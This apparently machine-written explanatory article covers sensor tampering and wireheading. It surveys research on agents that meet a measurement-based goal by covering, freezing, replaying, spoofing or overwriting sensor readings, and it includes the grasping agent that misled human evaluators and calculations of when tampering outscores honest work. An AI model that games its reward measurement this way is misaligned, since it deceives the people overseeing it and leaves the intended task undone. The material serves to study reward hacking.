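# Sensor tampering: how an agent can meet a measurement-based goal by blocking or faking the sensor

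## What a sensor-defined goal is

Sensor tampering means changing what a sensor reports without bringing about the outcome the report should indicate. It is a problem in designing artificial agents, which are programs or robots that choose actions to pursue a goal. Designers often have to define the goal by a sensor's output, so an agent that can affect the sensor may be able to meet the goal without doing the task.

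The standard example is a cleaning robot imagined in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways machine learning systems might cause accidents. The robot's designers want a clean office and reward it for seeing no mess. The robot could earn that reward by cleaning, but it could also close its eyes, cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. The robot is hypothetical, but it is common for a system to have a sensor and a rule that turns the sensor's output into reward.

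### From the office to the reward

The state of the world includes where the dirt, the furniture and the robot are, and what is in front of the robot's lens. A sensor, here the camera, responds to part of that state and produces a reading, the picture. A program called the reward function takes the picture and returns a number, the observed reward, which is the only score the robot receives. The robot then picks an action, which changes the state, and the camera takes its next picture.

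The camera and the computer that runs the reward function are part of the office, just as the dirt is. This is easy to forget because the theory of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards) treats reward as something the environment supplies. Amodei and colleagues point out that some physical device has to compute the reward, even one as abstract as a board game score, and that an agent with a wide enough range of action could interfere with the device.

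Reinforcement learning has standard names for the parts of this loop. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment. An *observation* is the information the sensors provide about the state, such as a camera reading. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose its actions. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Because chance affects each run, researchers judge a policy by its *expected return*, the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

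Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give these parts symbols. At time step $t$ the world is in state $S_t$ and the agent takes action $A_t$. The next state follows with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$. The sensor turns the state into an observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

Here $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the sensor's output currently relates to the things that matter for the task. A clean lens and a covered lens correspond to different values of it. The reward function then turns the observation into the observed reward, in the simplest case

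$$R_t = R(O_t; \Theta^R_t)$$

where $\Theta^R_t$ stands for the version of the rule that is in force at that moment. A policy $\pi(A_t \mid O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t)$ gives the probability of each action in the light of everything the agent has so far observed and done. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t R_t]$.

In this version, a single camera provides input to the reward function and lets the robot see where it is going. Designers could instead use a ceiling camera for scoring and have the robot steer by its own. A robot that covers a shared camera also loses information it may need, which it would keep if it covered only the ceiling camera.

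### Goals about the state and goals about the reading

Everitt and colleagues separate the observed reward from the *intended reward*, which is the number the agent would receive if the measurement tracked the intended task perfectly. Writing $R^*$ for the intended reward function, the designers of the cleaning robot have two possible goals to choose between:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R^*(S_t)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R(O_t)\Big]$$

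A clean office meets the goal on the left, which is a function of the state. The goal on the right is a function of the reading, so a picture without visible mess is enough to meet it.

Designers would rather have the goal on the left, but they write the one on the right because the machine can access the state only through its sensors. Its program receives a picture of part of the office, for example, rather than the office itself. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of partially observed goals, in which the task is to bring the outside world into some condition that the agent can confirm only through imperfect perception. Designers also need a goal they can check quickly. They might like to reward the robot according to how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so they settle for a question that takes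 less time to answer, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

Adding a human observer does not remove the problem, because the observer is another sensor, with different weaknesses from a camera's. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains problems in AI alignment, describes a machine whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The machine has a video camera pointed at the room, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on the plate. This works as long as the button press and the apricot coincide. It may fail if the machine can easily make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, or alter the connection between the button and the signal the machine receives.

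The article also uses a toy model to explain why the substitution can look harmless for a long time. The variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the environment, and the designers care about $E_1$, which equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. Early in training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that it can affect only $E_1, \ldots, E_m$. The other variables stay at zero, and while they do, the reward equals $E_1$. Later the agent can take a wider range of actions. It can then get reward while $E_1$ is 0 by giving $E_{m+1}, \ldots, E_n$ certain non-zero values, which is easier than getting reward with real apricots. For the cleaning robot, one of these variables could be the position of a cloth that might hang over the lens. As long as the cloth stays in the cupboard, a goal about the office and a goal about the picture give the same rewards, so the designers cannot tell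 from the scores which goal the robot has learned.

In principle, a good goal can still be written in terms of readings. Amodei and colleagues note that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. A complete record of what an agent has done and observed is enough to assign a probability to each possible state of the world, and a reward function can work from those probabilities. If the record contains the command that drew a cloth over the lens, the blank picture that follows is no evidence of a clean floor. But such a function often has to account for complicated dependencies over long periods, and Amodei and colleagues judge it too hard to use in many practical cases. The goals designers can write down are usually closer to "count the messes in the current picture".

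### Tampering with the input, tampering with the rule, and gaming

An agent that maximises observed reward can interfere with different parts of the process that produces that reward. Everitt and colleagues classify what they call reward tampering by which part the agent alters.

In *reward-function-input tampering*, the agent corrupts the information that the reward function receives. The reward function stays as the designers wrote it and correctly scores its input, but that input is misleading. The robot that closes its eyes is one example. Another is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite positioning receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

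A robot's camera picture can change for innocent reasons, such as the robot turning its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only when it takes the relationship between the readings and the task-relevant features of the world outside its intended range of variation. They specify task-relevant features because tampering may leave the relationship between the readings and the *whole* state unchanged. If a robot holds a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture no longer shows whether the room is dirty.

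*Reward function tampering* is a change to the rule itself. The cleaning robot would commit it by rewriting the mess-counting program so that the program returned the top score for any picture at all. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid world of rocks and diamonds, in which the agent earns

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

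The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the parameters should be $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The agent starts with a faulty rule that rewards rocks instead. If it walks past a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the rule. If it steps on the tile that holds a parameter, the parameter changes sign. An agent that maximises its observed reward does best by setting both parameters to $+1$ and then delivering both rocks and diamonds. The counts of rocks and diamonds are still accurate, but the agent has changed the reward for each rock. Walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as reward function tampering, even though the agent changes no parameters, because the designers were relying on that feedback to fix the rule.

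Everitt and colleagues draw causal diagrams in which each case is a different route from an action to a later reward. The intended route runs through the state of the world, $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. Input tampering takes the route $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, and function tampering takes a shorter one, $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. Everitt and colleagues also propose agent designs that remove the incentive to use the two tampering routes.

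Gaming a badly chosen measure is different from both, because the agent leaves the path intact and the fault lies in the quantity the designers chose. If they reward the robot for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes in order to clean them. The camera shows real dirt, the program counts real clean-ups, and the robot gets the reward the rule specifies. If they instead reward it for using bleach, because cleaner offices usually use more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain, and an accurate meter will record every drop. A camera that no robot could cover or deceive would prevent the closed-eyes trick but not the wasting of bleach.

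These labels partly overlap in the literature. Everitt and colleagues first say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false input to the reward function produces an undeserved reward. The broader term *reward hacking*, as Amodei and colleagues use it, covers all of these cases because it applies whenever an agent finds a solution that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose.

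Some cases are also borderline. A robot that throws an opaque sheet over a spill has not altered its camera or its program, but it has changed how dirt appears in the picture. Under the definition above, it has tampered with the input, because the sheet hides the dirt from the camera as a cloth on the lens would. Whether an act counts as tampering depends partly on what the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary mathematical model of an agent and its environment does not label any part of the environment as "the reward function", and that without this label there is no fact about whether the agent has tampered with it.

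### Where "wireheading" comes from

Much of the older writing on these problems uses the word "wireheading", which comes from an experiment on rats. In Montreal, a graduate student named Peter Milner was teaching James Olds, a psychologist with almost no experience of brain surgery, to implant electrodes. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that in the first rat Olds operated on, the electrode ended up well forward of its target in the midbrain. Olds put the rat on a table top and switched on the current from time to time. If he did so when the rat was in a particular corner, it tended to go back there, and when he changed the spot, the rat's preference changed too. Olds and Milner then used a box in which a rat pressed a bar for the current, and they published those results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

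Papers on AI tend to retell this as a story about rats that forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues attribute that account to the 1954 paper, while Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that rats starved in later experiments. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports that one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave them painful foot shocks to reach the current, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal. The effect depended on where the electrode was placed, and rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably when they had the pedal all day.

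The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. It was Larry Niven's name for someone addicted to a device that plugs into the head and stimulates the brain's pleasure centre. In his novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published under another title in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969, a man seems to have starved to death while using one.

AI researchers borrowed the term for an agent that takes direct control of its reward signal, but they disagree about whether covering a camera qualifies. Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the reward function's program or its output, which excludes the robot's closed eyes. Amodei and colleagues use it for an agent that interferes with the physical implementation of its reward, and their example is a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. Although this example involves a sensor, they discuss the robot's closed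 eyes under a separate heading.

Other authors use the word more broadly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) applies it to the "delusion box", a device proposed by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that an agent can use to alter its own observations. The box is a function $d: \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{O}$ that replaces each true observation with another, and closing one's eyes fits this description well. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the word to subverting either evidence or reward. In its model, a principal looks at the true state and assigns an inner reward $\check{r}$, but the agent receives only $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ is any distortion the agent has introduced. If the agent has modified its reward sensor to always report 1, then $d_s(\check{r}) = 1$ whatever the inner reward was. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration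 of reinforcement learning agents, likewise uses the word for an agent that takes control of its reward signal, its sensors, or both.

More recent papers still define wireheading differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulation of the measurement process and ties it to the observation channel, which makes sensor tampering the central case. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies the word to an agent that can refill its own internal satiation signal, a reward whose total is provably capped. Despite the cap, an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to refill the signal in both tasks tested, and it did worse at them than it did without the signal.

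## Ways to change the reading without changing the world

A robot can interfere with a camera's reading of a dirty floor at every step between the floor and the reward function. Light from the floor crosses the room and enters the lens, and a chip behind the lens turns it into data. A computer holds the data in memory until the reward function reads them. Some methods of interference need only a rug, while others need access to the computer. A method that satisfies one goal may fail to satisfy another.

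*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), an earlier version of the work on reward tampering described above, gives a procedure for finding the weak points. Designers draw the causal path from the agent's actions to its reward. For each signal and each function on the path, such as the function that turns the scene into a picture, they ask whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could alter it. Both questions are needed because a signal can mislead even when nobody has altered it.

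### From the floor to the computer's memory

The robot can leave the camera alone and hide the mess. If it sweeps dirt under a rug, the camera accurately records the rug but not the dirt beneath it. Hiding a mess can fool people too. Amodei and colleagues use a mess under the rug to illustrate how a user can be pleased with work that a detailed inspection would fault.

If the camera is mounted on the robot, the robot can also point it elsewhere. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for not seeing dirt and points its sensors at the clean parts of the room. Designers cannot simply forbid the robot from turning its camera, because it has to do so to work. A fixed ceiling camera prevents this, but the robot may still be able to push the dirt into a corner the camera does not cover.

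The robot can interfere with the light travelling from the floor to the lens. For example, it could switch off the lamps, and the camera would correctly record a dark room. Amodei and colleagues suggest experiments in physics simulations rich enough for an agent to distort its own view by altering the light waves around it.

An agent can disable a camera by covering the lens or cutting the cable. A covered camera keeps sending frames, all of them black, but if the cable is cut, the computer receives nothing and the software does whatever its programmers chose for that case. Everitt and Hutter imagine a surveillance agent that is rewarded for low crime and short-circuits its cameras, so that they black out and no crime appears.

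The robot can also keep the camera signal running but stop it from showing the room's current state, either by freezing a single frame or by replaying an earlier recording. Both methods use genuine pictures from the right camera, so the robot doesn't have to fake any, but it does need pictures from a time when the room looked right. The clock on the wall stops in a frozen frame, while in a replay it runs but shows the wrong time.

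An agent can fake a camera's reading by putting a picture in front of the lens. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on teaching machines goals about the outside world, describes a machine with a neural network that has learned from examples to tell successful bridge-building from everything else. The machine could make this network register success by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its designers could add training examples of a television placed in front of the camera, labeled as failures. But they would have to anticipate every such trick, and the rest of the machine may keep learning while the network that evaluates it stays the same.

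A fake can produce a false reading even if it would not convince a person. In another of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a factory robot puts up pieces of coloured tape until its reward function reports that the task is done. They took the idea from altered stop signs that researchers had designed to fool self-driving cars. A reward function that relies on a neural network may have similar errors, because some inputs that look meaningless or harmless to people cause such networks to give badly wrong answers.

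A fake can also cover just part of what the agent observes. In a second version of their world of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues let the agent observe only the four tiles to its upper right, and reward it for the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. When the agent steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears on one of the four observed tiles. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like small pictures taped to parts of a lens. The agent gets the highest score by filling all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes vanish.

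Once the picture has reached the computer, it is only data, and an agent with access to the machine can overwrite it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, distinguish two ways of doing this. The agent can replace the observation itself with the one that scores highest,

$$o_{\max} = \arg\max_{o} R(o),$$

for example by giving the reward function a stored image in place of the live one. Or it can change the mapping that produces observations, so that $O_t(s) = o_{\max}$ for every state $s$. With a camera, this could mean altering its software so that every scene comes out as the same image. The reward is equal in both cases. Neither change gains the agent anything if its reward does not depend on the observation.

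An agent that tampered further along the path from sensor to reward would be changing the reward function or the reward itself. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a program that administers a computer system notices that a variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it again. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* traces tampering with the reward function's input to the agent's partial view of the world, so the problem can arise even when an agent can't access its own code.

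Everitt and colleagues suggest, in a loose definition, how to tell whether a reading still depends on what matters for the task. They ask whether changing the relevant feature of the world, for example by spilling coffee on the floor, would change the reward function's input a moment later. The spill would change the picture from a working camera, but not if a cloth covered the lens, a photograph was placed in front of it, the frame was frozen or the file was overwritten.

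### The grasping agent

In an early case, a trained agent exploited the camera's viewpoint. The agent controlled a simulated robotic hand and was supposed to grasp an object. People gave feedback on its behaviour, and a reward model, a program that learns to predict such judgements, supplied the reward. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if the hand was grasping the object. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, recounts the case from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017).

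The trick depends on how a camera turns a scene with depth into a flat picture. If the camera is at the origin and faces along the $Z$ axis, a simple lens model puts a point at $(X, Y, Z)$ in the picture at

$$(x, y) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right),$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Multiplying $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same positive number leaves $(x, y)$ unchanged, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same spot. A hand halfway between the camera and a ball can therefore cover the same part of the picture as a hand that is holding the ball. It looks twice as large as it would at the ball's distance, but an evaluator can easily miss that.

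The camera worked properly throughout, and the agent did not cover the lens or alter any frames. The camera's view was ambiguous about depth before training began, and the agent only had to move to a place where that ambiguity mattered. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

It is less clear whether the behaviour was input tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. While the hand was in the way, the picture depended very little on whether the fingers held anything, much as a picture of a sheet does not depend on the spill beneath it. But a grasping robot has to bring its hand near the object, and at some angles the hand will block the view even during a good attempt. Krakovna and colleagues classify the case as an error in the human feedback rather than as reward tampering. The error made the reward model inaccurate, and they say that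 further feedback can correct attempts to exploit such errors.

The agent has been described as having "learned to fool the human evaluator", but it could have done this without representing the evaluator at all. If people approve of movements that look like grasps from one angle, training will favour those movements. The agent was a small simulated system from 2017, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often later agents do the same.

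### What a missing picture is worth

Whether blinding works depends on the value that the reward function assigns when the signal is missing. Let $\varnothing$ stand for whatever reaches the reward function at that point, such as a black frame or an error code, and let $m = R(\varnothing)$ be the reward it produces. At any given step, blinding the camera raises the observed reward if

$$m > R(o),$$

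where $o$ is the picture that the working camera would have delivered. If $m$ is the highest reward available, no picture of a clean office can beat a covered lens. If $m$ is the lowest, covering the lens never gains anything.

A black frame can give the cleaning robot the highest or the lowest possible $m$, depending on how the program scores the image. Majha and colleagues describe a robot that receives a negative reward when it sees dirt or disorder and zero when it sees none. Suppose the goal is that no mess is visible, and the program subtracts one point for each visible mess. A black frame then scores zero, which is the maximum. If the goal is instead that a clean floor is visible, and the program adds one point for each floor tile it recognises as clean, a black frame still scores zero, but zero is now the minimum. To meet this second goal without cleaning, the robot needs a false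 picture of a clean floor.

The comparison also explains a remark by Amodei and colleagues that capping the reward cannot stop the robot from closing its eyes. A cap removes rewards above some limit, which helps against strategies that earn very high scores. But the robot with its eyes closed gets only the ordinary score for a spotless office, so any cap low enough to reduce that score would also reduce the score of a robot that had actually cleaned the office.

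*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* distinguishes reward hacking from wireheading. It calls for better reward specification to address the first, and for designs in which agents cannot control their reward signals to address the second. Blinding fits partly in each category. It interferes with the observation channel, which makes it wireheading in that paper's sense, but a better specification can remove the reward for blinding even though the robot can still cover the lens. Better specification does much less against spoofing, because a good enough fake earns the same reward as a floor that is really clean.

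Requiring a visible clean floor would often penalise a robot that had not tampered with the camera, because desks hide parts of the floor, lamps fail, and the robot's own arm gets in the way. Designers might therefore choose a more lenient rule, such as keeping the last score until the picture returns, or averaging several cameras so that a single fault matters less. The table compares these forms of goal, assuming that the robot can physically carry out each kind of tampering.

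| Form of the goal | Blinding | Freezing | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of a signal ("no mess is visible") | Works with any blank picture | Works if the held frame shows no mess | Works with any picture that shows no mess |
| Presence of a signal ("a clean floor is visible") | Fails | Works if the held frame shows a clean floor | Works if the program accepts the fake as a clean floor |
| Last known value (the score holds while the signal is missing) | Works if the last picture scored well | Works if the held frame scored well | Works, and one false picture followed by blinding is enough |
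| Average of several sensors | Depends on how a missing sensor counts | Holds one sensor's share of the score | Raises one sensor's share of the score |

Under the last-known-value rule, blinding has the same effect as freezing. The robot can clean the office, or wait for somebody else to clean it, and then cover the lens. The score stays good even when the floor gets dirty again. If the robot covers the lens while the floor is dirty, it keeps a bad score until the picture returns.

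Averages are harder to judge, because "the average" is not a complete rule until the designers have said what happens to a missing sensor. Take four cameras that each give 1 for a clean view and 0 for a dirty one. If one view is clean and three are dirty, the average is

$$\frac{1 + 0 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.25.$$

Suppose the robot unplugs the three cameras with dirty views. If a missing camera counts as 0, the average stays at 0.25. If the program drops missing cameras and averages the rest, the result is $1/1 = 1$, a perfect score from the only camera still running. Dropping a camera raises the average whenever its score is below the average, so this rule rewards the robot for disconnecting the cameras that show the most dirt. The rule is a natural one to write because a broken camera normally gives no information about the floor.

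Amodei and colleagues mention taking the minimum of several rewards as an alternative to averaging. If a missing camera counts as 0, the minimum falls to 0 as soon as the robot unplugs any of them. To raise the score by spoofing, the robot has to fake the picture from every camera with a dirty view, because one accurate 0 keeps the score at 0. With an average, each fake picture raises the score, and in the example one fake lifts it from 0.25 to 0.5. Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviour may still affect all the rewards together. Switching off the lights would do this if all four cameras checked for the absence of messes.

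### Blinding and spoofing in one notation

The self-delusion function $d_s$ in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which turns the principal's inner reward $\check{r}$ into the reward $r$ that the agent receives, puts these methods into a common form. When nothing has interfered with the signal, $d_s$ is the identity function and $r = \check{r}$. A constant function returns the same value whatever the inner reward was:

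$$d_s(\check{r}) = c \quad \text{for every } \check{r}.$$

Blinding the camera gives $c = m$, the value of a missing signal. Placing a photograph $o^*$ in front of it gives $c = R(o^*)$, the value of that photograph. Both make the reward constant and differ only in what the constant is. In a toy model with rewards from $-3$ to $3$, the paper calls the constant $-3$ a bad delusion and the constant $3$ a good one. A reinforcement learning agent that could choose its own distortion always chose $3$. Covering the lens is a good delusion for a robot that must avoid seeing messes, but a bad one if the robot must see a clean floor.

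To tell blinding from spoofing, the distortion has to act one link earlier, on the observation. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use a function of this type, $d: \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{O}$, for their delusion box. If $o_t$ is the picture that an undisturbed camera would deliver at time $t$, the agent's reward is $R(d_t(o_t))$, and the methods become:

$$
\begin{aligned}
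\text{blinding:} \quad & d_t(o_t) = \varnothing \\
\text{fixed picture:} \quad & d_t(o_t) = o^* \\
\text{freezing at time } \tau\text{:} \quad & d_t(o_t) = o_\tau \quad (t \geq \tau) \\
\text{replay with delay } k\text{:} \quad & d_t(o_t) = o_{t-k}
\end{aligned}
$$

A more selective spoof would erase only the dirt from each frame. This function is not constant, because the furniture, the people and the clock still appear as they are, but it makes the reward constant because no frame shows any dirt.

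The grasping agent does not fit this second version. Its camera delivered each picture unchanged, so $d$ was the identity, and it was the scene in front of the lens that misled. The agent fits the reward version only if the principal is an ideal judge who can tell a real grasp from a false one. The human evaluator is then part of $d_s$, which turned an inner reward for failure into an observed reward for success.

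A constant function also destroys information, because nobody can recover the inner reward from its output. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares self-delusion to deciding to look inside a fridge while holding a picture of milk before one's eyes. The person already knows what they will see, so looking gives them no information about the milk. Other distortions can be just as misleading without losing information. The paper's toy model includes one that reverses the sign of every reward, $d_s(\check{r}) = -\check{r}$, and anyone who knows about it can recover the inner reward by reversing the sign again.

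## When tampering scores higher than doing the task

Covering a lens or putting up a fake picture takes time that a robot could spend cleaning. Whether tampering is worth that time depends on each plan's total score over a whole run. A small example with invented numbers can show this.

### An invented example

A cleaning robot starts a 20-step shift in an office with four messes. At every step it loses one point for each mess visible in the camera's picture. It needs three steps to clean a mess, which stays visible until those steps are over. A robot that cleans therefore loses four points a step for the first three steps, three points a step for the next three, and so on:

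$$-(3 \times 4 + 3 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 + 3 \times 1) = -30$$

The floor is clean after 12 steps, and the robot loses nothing for the rest of the shift.

Instead, the robot can spend two steps covering the lens. It loses eight points during those steps because the camera still shows all four messes, and then the picture goes blank. If the program finds no mess in a blank picture, the robot's total is $-8$, which is 22 points higher than its total for cleaning.

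The designers could close this gap by scoring a blank frame as four messes. Covering the lens would then lose the robot four points at every step, for a total of $-80$, the same as doing nothing all shift. To score higher, the robot would need a fake picture of a clean floor, and it would lose four points for each step it spent installing one. The break-even point is 7.5 steps, so a fake that takes five steps to install still beats cleaning, with a total of $-20$, while one that takes eight steps does slightly worse, with $-32$.

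| Plan | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the four messes | −30 | −30 |
| Cover the lens, blank frame scored as no mess | −8 | −80 |
| Cover the lens, blank frame scored as four messes | −80 | −80 |
| Install a fake picture in five steps | −20 | −80 |
| Install a fake picture in eight steps | −32 | −80 |

The intended reward here subtracts one point per step for each mess actually on the floor. All the tampering plans get the same intended reward because none of them removes any mess.

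The designers might also inspect the camera and fine the robot $C$ points if they find that it has tampered. If they catch it with probability $p$, the fine lowers its expected total by $pC$. Under the original rule, covering the lens beats cleaning only if

$$-8 - pC > -30, \quad \text{that is,} \quad pC < 22.$$

If inspectors catch half of all tampering, any fine above 44 points makes cleaning the better plan. If they catch a tenth of it, the fine has to exceed 220 points. The five-step fake gains the robot less, so it is no longer the better plan once $pC$ reaches 10. These figures assume that the fine reaches the robot's reward by a route the cloth does not block.

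### What the comparison depends on

All these cases fit one inequality. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the run and $H$ the highest total the agent can earn honestly. Let $k$ be the number of steps it takes to tamper, $u$ the reward per step during that time, and $f$ the reward per step that the false reading earns afterwards. Tampering pays if

$$k u + (T - k) f - pC > H.$$

In the first version of the example, $k = 2$, $u = -4$, $T = 20$, $f = 0$ and $H = -30$. The inequality assumes that the agent has access to the sensor. It also treats time as the only drawback of tampering, though a real robot might use up materials or damage itself.

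A longer run often favours tampering, because the robot makes the fake once and benefits from it at every later step. In the example, a longer shift alone would change nothing, since the robot loses no points after step 12 with either a clean floor or a picture of one. But if somebody spills coffee at the start of step 13, the honest robot loses three more points while it cleans up, which brings its total to $-33$. The robot with the eight-step fake stays at $-32$ because the picture hides the spill, so it now scores higher. In an office that keeps getting dirty, even a fake that loses the robot many points at first may eventually score higher than cleaning.

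That reasoning assumes that the tampering lasts. Suppose the robot steers by the camera, so it cannot clean while the cloth is on, and a colleague removes the cloth for good after step 10. The robot has lost eight points by then, and it loses another 28 if it cleans for the remaining ten steps. Its total of $-36$ is worse than if it had cleaned from the start. Covering the camera scores higher than cleaning from the start only if the cloth stays on until at least the end of step 14.

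A robot can tamper with its sensor and still do the task. If it steers by a second camera, it could cover the scoring camera with a cloth and then clean the floor unobserved. It would finish by step 14 and lose only eight points, even if somebody removed the cloth after that. But if the robot expects the cloth to stay on, cleaning earns it no extra reward.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves a result for an extreme case in which tampering is free, always available and perfectly effective. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, $a_w$, produces a reading worth 1 in every state, while actions that affect the reading only by changing the world earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. The agent discounts the future, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $0 \leq \gamma < 1$. Tampering at every step is then worth

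$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that does the task now and behaves as well as possible afterwards gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Tampering therefore scores higher by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ for every value of $\gamma$, including $\gamma = 0$, where only the next reward counts.

The cleaning robot does not meet these assumptions. Covering the lens takes two steps, and no false reading can score higher than a clean floor. A robot with $\gamma = 0$ would have no reason to start covering the lens, because it loses four points on the first step whether it covers or cleans. When tampering starts with a loss, an agent has a reason to tamper only if it gives some weight to later rewards.

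*Satisfied, Not Solving* reports how large a penalty for each tampering action must be before an agent stops tampering. The agent has to take a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it also earns reward for relieving internal needs that grow over time. A tampering action resets those needs to zero. In a small grid version of the task, an exact calculation showed that tampering without a penalty was worth only 0.012 when the needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. The best policy stopped tampering once the penalty exceeded 0.0114 in the slow case and 0.035 in the fast one. It reached the goal at every penalty, including zero, so any tampering was in addition to doing the task.

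The trained agents described earlier, which did badly at the task, worked on a larger version of it. With no penalty for tampering, their total discounted reward was about 0.7, while the best routes that reached the goal earned at least 1.46 on the same layouts. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 training runs solved the task, but with a penalty of 0.01 only three did. The agents' actions stayed close to random when there was no penalty, so the paper treats the result mainly as a failure to learn the task. An agent can therefore tamper even when another plan would earn it more reward. The inequality describes the best plan but doesn't show whether trained agents maximise reward at all.

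### The delusion box

The robot in the example knows that covering the lens will work, but Ring and Orseau consider agents that may be unsure whether they can tamper. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the delusion box, which alters the agent's observations as the program specifies. The box leaves observations unchanged until the agent reprograms it. The agent can use the box without penalty, and the world outside the box has no access to the program.

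Ring and Orseau's agents are idealised, in that no real computer could carry out their full calculation. Each agent starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could describe, discards the environments that conflict with what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The four types of agent differ mainly in what gives them utility.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1 and can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it can still observe the world.

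The *goal-seeking agent* gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and every step of delay halves the value. It uses the box if it can produce false evidence sooner than it can reach the goal. Suppose the false evidence takes three steps and the real task takes ten. Using the box is then worthwhile once the agent thinks the box exists with a probability above

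$$2^{3-10} = \frac{1}{128}.$$

Like a robot whose goal depends on a picture, this agent has to falsify the picture itself and may blind itself by doing so.

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes mistakes in a complicated world, so it programs the box to produce something predictable, such as the same frame forever, and loses its view of the world.

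The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the outside world from observations that it has written itself, so using the box constantly would defeat its purpose. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version of this agent will not use the box consistently, though this leaves room for occasional use. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. But in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which proposes basing utility on a learned model of the world instead, Hibbard points out that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is very specialised. For example, an agent whose only goal is to learn about an office has no particular reason to clean it.

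For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau work out how confident it must be before it uses the box. Hibbard's version of the argument uses two bounds. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let $r$ be its average reward without the box. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not, so the attempt is worth at least $q$. If it does not try, it gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so this choice is worth at most $qr + (1-q)$. The agent is sure to prefer the box when

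$$q > qr + (1 - q).$$

Collecting the terms in $q$ gives $q(2 - r) > 1$, or

$$q > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

The threshold is two thirds if the average honest reward is 0.5, one half if it is 0, and about 0.91 if it is 0.9. An agent that already does well honestly therefore needs more confidence before it gives up that reward to try the box.

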